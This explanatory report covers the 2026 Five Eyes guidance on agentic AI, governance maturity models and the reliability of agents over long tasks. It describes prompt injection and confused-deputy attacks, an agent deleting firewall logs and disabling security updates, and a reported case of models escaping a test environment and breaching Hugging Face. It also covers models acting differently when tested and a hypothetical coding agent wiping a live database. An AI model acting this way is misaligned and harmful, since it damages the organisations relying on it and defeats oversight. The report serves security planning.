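# Adopting autonomous AI agents while governance and security practice are immature

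## What AI agents are and what the 2026 guidance says about them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. A tool is any program or service the agent can call, such as an email account, a database or a payment system. In older automation, a programmer writes out every step beforehand, whereas a person gives an agent a goal and the model works out the steps as it goes, often without anyone approving each one.

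In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and five partner agencies abroad published joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to give agents only low-risk work and to plan for the possibility that an agent may behave unexpectedly.

### How an agent carries out a request

Suppose an accounts clerk types a request to check whether the invoice the printing firm sent on Tuesday matches the order, and to pay it if it does.

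A chatbot that only answers questions could explain how to compare the two documents, or point out a difference if the clerk pasted them in. The clerk would then decide whether to pay.

With an agent, the request first goes to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The harness combines the firm's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a description of each tool into one long text for the model. The model responds with a plan (find the invoice, find the order, compare them, pay) and a first tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. Here, the call is to search the mailbox for messages from the printer. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole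 text again, now including the invoice, and produces the next call, to the order database.

Suppose the order was for 5,000 leaflets and the invoice bills 5,500. The plan had no step for this. The model might search for a later email that changed the order, send the clerk a question, or treat a ten per cent overrun as normal in printing and call the payment system. The clerk's request does not determine which of these is right. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call, or until the harness stops it. The reasoning chain is the sequence of intermediate thoughts, decisions and tool results that leads from the request to the payment.

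If the chatbot misjudges the extra 500 leaflets, nothing is paid until the clerk acts on its answer, whereas the agent's mistake leads directly to a payment. The US National Security Agency drew the same contrast when it announced the joint guidance, writing that generative AI typically requires a person to validate its output, while developers design agents to operate autonomously (NSA, 2026). The same LLM can serve as a chatbot or an agent, depending on whether the harness carries out what the model writes. If the harness holds every payment until the clerk consents, the agent is close to a chatbot as far as payments go.

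ASD and its partners list four things that set agents apart from older LLM systems: they accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, follow goal-directed behaviours and create long-term plans. The underspecified objectives are probably the biggest concern for an adopter. For example, "Pay the invoice if it matches" leaves unclear what the agent should do if the quantities differ.

### Harness, memory, sub-agents, prompt injection and least privilege

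If the invoice agent's harness blocks every payment above £500, that limit holds whatever the model writes, provided the harness has no flaw and the agent has no other way to reach the money. ASD (2026) defined the harness as the orchestration layer around one or more models, covering planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents. It concluded that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to capability as the model inside it, and that a mid-tier model in a good harness can match a top model.

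That conclusion rests on cyber security benchmarks, which test the ability to find and exploit software flaws. ASD also consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all have their own harnesses. Nobody knows how large the effect is in invoice processing. Still, permissions, memory and tool access are all part of the harness, so a buyer who knows only which model a product uses knows rather little about what the product can do.

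Memory is whatever the harness stores from one step or job and shows to the model later, such as a note that this printer always bills in two instalments. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a job. For example, the invoice agent might start one to go through twelve attachments and report only the totals. Some systems create sub-agents without a person asking for them. Several agents that pass tasks, messages or results to one another form a multi-agent system. Microsoft's MDASH, a harness for finding software vulnerabilities, coordinates more than 100 agents.

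Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agencies' example is a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attack works because the harness combines the user's words and outside material into one text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. ASD has since said that nobody can fix the problem in AI and has urged controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

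Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked. The principle is much older than AI, but it matters more for agents because it limits what an agent can do if it follows a malicious instruction.

### The joint guidance and its five families of risk

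ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the joint guidance with two US agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom. These five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. NCSC-NZ's page for the document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), lists the publication date as 1 May 2026, but the NSA's press release is dated 30 April.

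The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it mainly covers agents built on LLMs. It addresses both attacks on agents and harm that agents cause without an attacker. The recommendations are organized by stage, from design and development to deployment and operation. Most of the duties of a company that buys and runs an agent fall under deployment and operation, but the agencies suggest that it consult the earlier sections when choosing a product.

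They sort the risks into five families:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task needs, so that one compromise does far more damage than it should.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, deceive their operators or follow an attacker's instructions.
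- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services, along which a single error or false output can spread.
- Accountability risks arise because opaque decisions, long delegation chains and bulky logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who answers for it.

A single failure can belong to several risk families. In the agencies' scenario for privilege risk, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the activity in the logs looks like a trusted agent's normal work.

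This incident begins with excess privilege, but the one-off review is a configuration fault, the other agents' trust is a structural problem, and the normal-looking logs are an accountability problem. The five risk families are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a single deployment than as categories for sorting incidents.

### The closing advice, and how much weight it can bear

The agencies end by telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Resilience means that work can continue when an agent fails, reversibility means that someone can undo what it did, and containment means that the damage stays within limits set in advance. The agencies acknowledge "powerful automation benefits" but ask organisations to give some of them up. For example, an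 invoice agent that waits for consent before each payment saves the clerk less time, which was presumably why the firm wanted it.

They ask for this only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but give no test for when that has happened. They are also not quite consistent about how far the restriction goes. In the introduction, they write that organisations should use agents *only* for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but in the conclusion they write that organisations should *begin* with such tasks. They also recommend combining human approval with agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took such actions. The likeliest reading is that organisations should start with low-risk work and have to justify any move beyond it. ASD (2026) later took this position itself, recommending lower-risk uses first, "before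 expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

The UK agency says in its own summary that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what the agent does. Elizabeth Greenberg quoted the summary in a news report.

The guidance is advice, which the agencies describe as general. They warn readers not to rely on it as legal advice and accept no liability for loss. They base it on expert judgement and invented scenarios, one for each family of risk. They give no measured failure rates, so readers cannot tell how often agents misbehave or how much any one control helps. They also do not rank their dozens of recommendations, so a small firm that can implement only a few must decide for itself which to choose.

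That is a weakness, but the central advice still holds. Planning for unexpected behaviour makes sense even if the behaviour is rare, as long as the possible damage is large and the precaution takes fairly few resources, which it often does on low-risk tasks with narrow access. In at least one recorded case, which ASD described in July 2026, OpenAI tested a group of its models on a benchmark of hacking ability. To obtain the answers, the models got out of their test environment, in part through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The case shows that agents can go well outside the task in pursuit of a goal, but not how often an office agent with its safeguards on would do anything comparable.

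### Agents inside ordinary cyber security

The agencies want organisations to manage AI agents with the security practices they already have, and reject the idea that agents need a separate discipline. These practices include secure design, several layers of defence, control of identities and access, continuous monitoring and incident response. An agent runs on software and hardware, works over networks and exchanges data with other services, so it faces many of the same threats as any IT system. An appendix lists the basics that organisations should have in place before deploying any agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a response plan that staff have rehearsed. In its announcement, CISA (2026) put alignment with existing security frameworks first among the recommendations.

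The agencies' scenarios mostly support this, including one they classify under behaviour. An insider asks a patching agent to install a security update on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because the organisation made two mistakes that a security engineer would have recognised twenty years ago. It gave the agent broad write access across the file system, and it had no check on whether the insider was entitled to make the request.

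In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. This involves no intruder or stolen password, and the agent may have stayed within its permissions throughout. Access control can limit the harm if someone has put the update settings out of the agent's reach, but it will not reveal that the goal was badly stated. The agencies partly acknowledge this problem when they write that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

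*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the NSA and CISA wrote with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since drawn a related distinction between cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target, and control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. An agent can cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment. Agents therefore seem to belong under ordinary cyber security, provided the people running it also check whether an agent with proper access is doing what its owner meant.

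### Official documents that followed in 2026

- By early June: an Australian addendum on government use of agents, covering oversight, evaluation and rollback, which Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* summarised.
- 13 July, by the dating of Digital Policy Alert (2026): ASD's update on harnesses.
- 24 July: ASD's statement on the OpenAI test, which repeated the main advice of the joint guidance.
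- 20 August: interim UK advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.
- By mid-September: guidance from ASD on how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk.
- By late September: an alert with mitigation advice, ASD's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.
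- 16 October: the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for handling control incidents, mainly during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.
- By early December: ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, on the places where developers try agents out.

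## Checking whether governance matches the agents in use

Governance maturity is how well an organisation's rules, named responsibilities, monitoring and enforcement fit the agents it runs. A bank with excellent controls on its staff can still score badly, because those controls may not work on a program that chooses its own next step. Some of the shortfall is outside an adopter's control because relevant standards are unfinished.

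ASD and its partners make four separate claims when they call the field immature: standards are unfinished, security tools have gaps, evaluation methods are unreliable, and governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

The claim about standards was right in May and still is, because NIST began its main effort, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), only in February. Through it, NIST writes voluntary guidelines on which industry can base standards, works with developers on the protocols that connect agents, and researches agent identity and security testing.

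In the same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still asking quite basic questions. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked industry how AI agents differ from other software agents and what standards exist for managing their identity and access. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the candidate standards include OAuth, an established protocol that lets an application act for a user with limited access. The NCCoE project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as an unknown company's agent that contacts a firm's sales desk.

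By autumn NIST had produced blog posts and drafts. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, appeared on 27 October. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. In an earlier NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applied the institute's general cyber security framework to AI. They wrote that NIST was still developing the more practical companion documents, which help organisations choose specific controls. Searches for the newer documents may need the term "super intelligence", or SI, which NIST now uses where it wrote "AI" in February.

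In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which lists ten risks specific to agents. A firm can use the list to ask what might go wrong, but cannot pass or fail it. In the joint guidance, the agencies criticise existing frameworks, including an older OWASP list, for concentrating on flaws in LLMs. That criticism is partly out of date, since their own reading list includes the new OWASP list. OWASP's project for scoring the severity of agent flaws found no widely accepted definition of agentic AI.

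The European standards body ETSI has finished EN 304 223, a baseline set of cyber security requirements for AI models and systems in general. The agencies list it as a resource but still call the relevant standards immature, presumably because EN 304 223 is not specific to agents.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that ranks job applicants will probably fall under these duties, but one that pays printers' invoices probably will not.

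### Gaps in security tools and evaluation methods

The agencies mention gaps in security tools without listing them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, was more specific, telling NIST that agents need fine-grained results from identity systems that are "still maturing". For example, a company's login system might confirm that an agent is working for a certain clerk but have no way to specify that the agent may pay only one particular invoice.

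Large companies describe a similar gap. ONUG's *Large Enterprise Requirements to Scale Agentic AI Part B* (2026) drew on polling by the group, which runs conferences for corporate IT buyers. The companies blamed slow adoption on a lack of governance and runtime controls, not on weak models. Runtime controls act while an agent is working, for example by blocking a tool call. The companies considered tool calls the riskiest thing agents do, and hesitated most where an agent would cross from one cloud, business unit or company to another. Security vendors are members of the OpenID Foundation and exhibit at events like ONUG's, so both organisations have some interest in describing a gap.

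The best evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of what developers publish about their agents. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent from public documents and emails with developers, but ran no tests of their own. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

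Nine of the 30 agents had documented sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously had none. Some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. An adopter would need these controls the first time something went wrong, so the agencies' claim about tools seems right, at least for products on sale in late 2025.

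The agencies write that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because current test results vary by scenario, can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. If that were literally true, their own advice to expand an agent's autonomy based on continuous evaluation would make little sense. It is more plausible that tests can find faults in an agent but cannot show that it has none, especially as some models behave differently when tested.

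Developers also rarely publish safety tests of the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on another company's model, and testing that model alone does not cover the harness. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Three of the 30 had documents on third-party testing.

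Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 were empty. The share of empty fields was 66% for business workflow agents and 44% for chat products, so the agents a company is most likely to buy for office work have the least public safety information. Their makers mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists compliance certificates for its Breeze agents and reports a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

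An empty field means only that the researchers found nothing public. The vendor may have run good tests and may share the results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer should ask for them and, in particular, whether the vendor tested the agent with its tools connected.

### Where rules for human staff break down

Organisations control their staff through identity, separation of duties, delegation and audit. These controls all depend on ordinary facts about people that organisations rarely write down.

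An account in a company's systems normally belongs to one person, but several agents may share one secret key, or an agent may work through an employee's account. The log can then show an employee's name beside a payment the employee never saw, and someone who steals the key can't be told apart from the agent. The agencies want every agent to have a unique cryptographic identity that it can prove. Few agents on the open web come close to this. Six of the 30 in the Index identify themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can verify their origin.

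Separation of duties means that whoever orders goods does not also approve the payment. Fraud then requires two people willing to risk their jobs, and an honest mistake has to get past two people who think differently. A company plainly breaks the rule if it gives both tasks to one agent, as in the joint guidance's procurement scenario. It can also break the rule less visibly by using two agents built on the same model, since a misleading invoice that gets past one may well get past the other. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The agencies suggest using separate agents to coordinate, read and act, and having several agents approve any action with moderate stakes. A second agent probably adds much less protection than a second person, unless it runs on a different model or checks against different information.

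A manager who delegates to a person knows who the deputy is, and the deputy can refuse a request that seems odd. If a junior clerk asked the finance director's assistant to approve a large payment, the assistant would want to know why. An agent with the same access may approve it without asking. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, because someone without permission gets a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. Agents also pass work to sub-agents that the operator may never see. The agencies would not let an agent delegate without approval unless the system records who granted what to whom and the grant expires.

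An auditor who finds a strange payment can ask the employee who made it to explain, and can usually expect that employee to do roughly the same thing in the same situation. An AI agent may act differently on two identical prompts, and any explanation it gives may not match what led to the payment. The logs are bulky and may not show the cause either, because tools can do things outside the monitored part of the system. If one agent planned the payment, another found the documents and a third paid, it may be impossible to establish which of them went wrong.

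NIST wrote in August 2026 that many of the identity problems with agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Ordinary software has long had its own accounts, and security teams know not to share keys or leave old accounts open, so much of the trouble with identity comes from neglecting existing practice. But the usual rules for software accounts are designed for a program that does the same thing every time, and the rules for staff are designed for a person with judgement and something to lose. An agent makes choices like an employee but can be copied like software, so neither set of rules fits by itself. The agencies' claim is strongest for separation of duties and audit, where better account management will not solve the problem.

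### What surveys show about readiness

The available surveys come from organisations with something to sell. McKinsey, which sells consulting on AI adoption, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

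In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that sells security training and certificates, 43% of organisations reported that more than half of their employees use AI agents regularly. Only 5% had a single agent platform, while 44% had two or three and 43% had four or more. Unapproved agents appeared early. Many organisations had no real-time inventory of their agents, could not consistently check permissions while agents were running, and could not fully trace what the agents did. Organisations without an agent security strategy often relied on existing compliance frameworks.

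These findings seem to conflict with ONUG's, since one group found agents spreading without controls and the other found companies holding back because they lack controls. Both could be true if official projects wait for approval while employees use agents without it. The surveys are weak evidence of exact percentages, because respondents may disagree on what counts as an agent and security companies often sponsor such research. They are more useful as a reason for a company to count its own agents.

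### Listing the agents and placing them on the OWASP model

OWASP published a model for this on 3 June 2026, in a report now available as *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. A company classifies each agent by type, assesses how mature its governance is, and checks whether the two match. This description follows Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

The agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not on it. For a first count, a company can look at which outside applications staff have connected to their work accounts, which access keys it has issued, what people have claimed on expenses, and which existing products have gained agent features. In a company with four platforms, one vendor's dashboard will miss much of this. Web traffic logs are not enough either,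 because some agents look like ordinary browsers.

The company should also ask its staff which agents they use, and promise not to punish them for their answers. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, told the same conference that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability".

For each agent, the register should list its owner, its purpose, the tools and accounts it can use, the actions it can take without approval, and how to stop it. A product name is not enough, because agents in the same product can differ in whether they need approval. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without it.

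**Classify each agent.** The examples in the last column are illustrations and not part of the model.

| Type | OWASP's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which staff adopt without the organisation's knowledge or approval | A salesperson connects a personal agent to the work mailbox |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a product, fully under the vendor's control | A mail program offers to draft and file replies |
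| AT2 | An AI platform connected to the organisation's data that cannot run arbitrary code | An agent searches company documents and updates customer records |
| AT3 | An agent that a non-programmer builds on a low-code platform and that acts on real data | An accounts clerk sets up an invoice agent |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | A developer's coding agent |
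| AT5 | A custom agent whose identity, tools and boundaries the organisation controls | An insurer builds its own claims agent |

**Find the governance level.** The four levels describe what the organisation does about its agents:

- At level 0, nobody recognises that agents pose risks of their own. There are no specific policies, and few logs.
- At level 1, there are pilot projects and a general AI policy, but no defined limits on autonomy, no rules for when an agent must hand over to a person, and no clear responsibility.
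- At level 2, formal policies require human involvement in high-impact decisions, somebody is named as owner, and the organisation keeps logs and a list of the system's components. It monitors only periodically.
- At level 3, the organisation treats agents as critical infrastructure. It monitors them continuously, can halt them with a kill switch, and has software that enforces its policies automatically.

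The model colours each combination of governance and deployment green, yellow or red. Green means that the governance matches the deployment, yellow means that the security team may not see everything, and red means that the agents have advanced beyond what the governance can handle. A company in a red cell can add controls designed for agents, or cut the agents' permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. Sotiropoulos advises starting with the most advanced agents and the riskiest work, which suits a small firm that cannot deal with everything at once.

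Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report, works for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems. Such companies benefit from advice to buy controls designed for agents. But cutting autonomy is an equally proper answer under the model, and it requires no purchase.

The types do not rank agents by danger. An in-house agent (AT5) that only reads weather data can do less harm than a clerk's invoice agent (AT3) with access to the bank account. AT0 differs from the other types because it describes whether anyone approved the agent, not what the agent can do. A coding agent that a developer secretly installed is both AT0 and AT4, and the company should judge it as AT4. None of the six descriptions covers several agents working together, so a multi-agent system needs a separate review even if each agent in it seems well governed.

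Governance can also vary within one organisation. A hospital's finance department may be at level 2 while its marketing department is at level 0, so it makes more sense to find the level that applies to each agent than to give the whole hospital a single level.

### A coding agent at level 1

Suppose a company that makes payroll software lets its thirty developers use a coding agent. The agent is AT4 because it writes code and runs it on the developer's laptop with the developer's credentials, some of which give access to the live customer database.

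The company is at level 1. It has a general AI policy and once paid a consultant to attack the agent, but nobody has written down which commands the agent may run, when it must stop and ask, or who is responsible for what it does, and nobody monitors it from day to day.

The combination fits the description of a red cell. A developer might ask the agent to fix a failing test. The agent concludes that the test data is out of date and resets the database, but it resets the live database because the laptop holds the credentials for that one. The company could first learn of this from customers whose payroll records are gone.

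One option is to raise governance to level 2. The company would name an owner, list the high-impact actions (changing live systems, deleting data, opening new outside connections), require a person's approval for each, and keep proper logs. This would probably take months and may not be enough, because an agent can run hundreds of commands between periodic reviews. Fogel argues that monitoring has to run at the same speed as the agents, so the company would also need at least live alerts and a kill switch from level 3.

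The other option is to cut the agent's autonomy. The company moves it into an isolated environment with a copy of the code and invented customer data, removes the live credentials, and lets it only propose changes for a developer to review. The agent is still AT4 because it still runs code, though if the isolation holds, the worst outcomes are a ruined test environment or a bad change that gets past the reviewer. But the agent can no longer investigate faults that appear only in the live system, which may be the ones developers most want help with.

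The company should cut autonomy first, because that takes only days, and then restore access gradually as the new controls take effect. Even the restricted agent needs a named owner from the start, or a developer in a hurry will eventually put the live credentials back.

### Who checks the level

This procedure depends entirely on the company's description of itself. Saleme makes this objection to the OWASP model in a blog post, *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*. Two organisations can both place themselves at level 3, one because its staff vouched for the controls and the other because outsiders attacked the controls and published the evidence. Both end up in the same cell, though a customer or regulator has far more reason to believe the second.

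SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a service company's controls, already separates design from operation. A Type I report describes the controls as designed, and a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period of time. Saleme wants a similar grade for every claim about agents, so that nobody claims more than the evidence supports. For example, evidence that a payment service refuses a bad request on arrival does not prove that it enforces its limit when the money moves.

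The objection is right, and it applies to the payroll company. A policy document proves that the company has a rule about live credentials, and a log might show that the rule blocked one command last week. Only someone who tries to get around the rule can find out whether it withstands an attack. ASD and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of high-privilege systems. Companies face less legal pressure to arrange them than Saleme expected, because he assumed that the EU's high-risk duties would apply from August 2026.

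An outside auditor can confirm that the kill switch works, that the register matches the accounts in use, and that the agent waits for consent. But without finished standards or reliable evaluation methods, the auditor cannot yet certify that the agent will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

A small firm that cannot afford an audit can get part of the benefit by asking someone who did not build the agent to do the checks. That person could ask the agent to do something forbidden, press the kill switch on an ordinary working day, and compare the register of agents with the accounts that called a tool in the past month.

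## Estimating how unpredictable an agent becomes over a long task

A company that has matched its controls to its agents still has to decide how long a task it can leave to one of them. Calling an agent unpredictable over a long task can mean any of four things, and the remedies differ. Suppose the accounts clerk asks the invoice agent to check a quarter's invoices against the orders, which takes about a hundred steps.

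- Errors can accumulate, because every step is another chance to misread a number or open the wrong file.
- The same request can lead to different actions. The agent might pay a disputed invoice on Monday and hold an identical one on Tuesday.
- An early choice can shape everything after it. If the agent decides at step 3 that two suppliers with similar names are one company, every later match depends on that decision.
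- The record can grow too long for anyone to review. The clerk could follow ten steps, but will not read a hundred along with every document the agent opened.

An agent can have one of these problems without the others. For example, it might merge the two suppliers every time, which would be repeatable but wrong.

ASD and its partners base their warning mainly on variation between runs and on records too long to review. They attribute the variation to randomness in the model's output, differences in the text it receives and changes in its environment. They also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They say little about accumulating errors, except that a chain of tools can turn a minor error into a major one. They give no figures, but researchers have measured much of this for agents working alone, while errors that pass between agents need separate treatment.

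### The arithmetic of a long job

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the same task 90% of the time, it needs to get 99.895% of steps right, which is about one error in 950 steps.

The same formula also gives a reason for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges it to show that an agent with per-step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to s. At 99% accuracy, that chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times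 as long.

Steps are hard to count in real work because one agent may do in a single step what another does in five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures tasks by how long skilled people need for them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be 2^(-t/h), where h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so h is called the agent's half-life.

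The table applies both formulas, assuming a hundred steps in the middle column and a half-life of four hours in the last.

| Success rate wanted | Errors the agent can afford | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 145 steps | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 in 449 steps | 77 minutes |
| 90% | 1 in 950 steps | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 1 in 9,950 steps | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 in 99,950 steps | 21 seconds |

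The times refer to human work, so a task that takes a clerk half an hour counts as half an hour even if the agent finishes it in one minute. On this model, if an agent can do half of all four-hour tasks, a company that needs 99% reliability should give it only jobs that a person could finish in under four minutes. METR's headline figures use the 50% mark, so an adopter who reads that an agent can handle four-hour tasks should ask how often it succeeds at them.

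### Testing the assumptions

Ord's formula fitted METR's 2025 data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Given the first figure, the formula predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. But Ord has since abandoned the formula's assumption that an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord wrote in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on.

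For a given half-life, a falling failure rate means that more of the failures come early, so the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones than the table suggests. Zhao cites curves that another researcher fitted to recent models. With a four-hour half-life, curves of that shape put the 99% limit between 12 seconds and about two minutes. These figures are only rough, because they extrapolate far beyond the few hundred tasks used to fit the curves, but they suggest that the 3.5-minute estimate is not too pessimistic.

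It is also unclear whether the failure rate really falls. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones. The overall curve therefore flattens even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Zhao proved that success curves like those METR publishes, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

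An agent's reliability varies considerably between tasks. When METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If only chance separated success from failure, the figure would be about 60%. An agent with a 50% success rate therefore completes some tasks nearly every time, others almost never, and the rest some of the time. A company that learns which of its own tasks the agent completes reliably, and assigns it those, can get a success rate well above the average.

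The step formula also assumes that a single error ruins the job. Agents often notice that a tool has returned an error message, or that a total does not add up, and try again. If the invoice agent makes an error at 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the hundred-step job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Noticing and correcting errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, and a buyer should look for both abilities.

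Errors may also cluster, as when one misread contract leads to five wrong entries. If errors still affect 1% of steps but arrive five at a time, about 82% of hundred-step jobs will contain none. That is a higher success rate than the formula implies, but the remaining jobs will be much worse than it implies.

### Steps get harder when the job is longer

The assumptions about repair and clustering make p^n too pessimistic. Two sets of experiments found that assuming a step is equally hard in a short job and a long one makes the estimate too optimistic.

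Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times as a job of 24 sums and eight times as a job of 48 that began with the same 24. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole job, but in only 573 of 800 when more followed. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap of about 31 percentage points between jobs of 48 and 96 sums. The largest cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the request. Going from 24 to 48 sums added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or roughly a paragraph of text.

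Sinha and colleagues made the steps even easier. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, including Qwen3-32B, the best of those that had to answer without first working anything out in writing. But Qwen3-32B's chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under p^n, that would mean a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below what the model achieved at the start. Its accuracy on individual turns had declined as the task went on.

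Both tasks are artificial, with no real tools or messy documents, and Zhao's two models are small by current standards. But the tasks show that the same agent can fail at a step it would manage in a shorter job, which a benchmark of finished tasks cannot show. Testing the invoice agent on ten invoices is therefore a poor guide to how it will process five hundred, even if every invoice is equally simple.

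### Running the same request several times

The average success rate does not show how much an agent varies from run to run. Suppose a company tests two agents on twenty requests, five times each, and both succeed in 80% of runs. One agent always gets the same sixteen requests right and the same four wrong. The other gets every request right four times out of five. The company can find out what the first agent's four failed requests have in common and give requests like them to a person, but any of the second agent's results could be wrong.

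Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's consistency as (2p - 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at each task scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs of each task scores 0. The consistent agent in the example scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.36.

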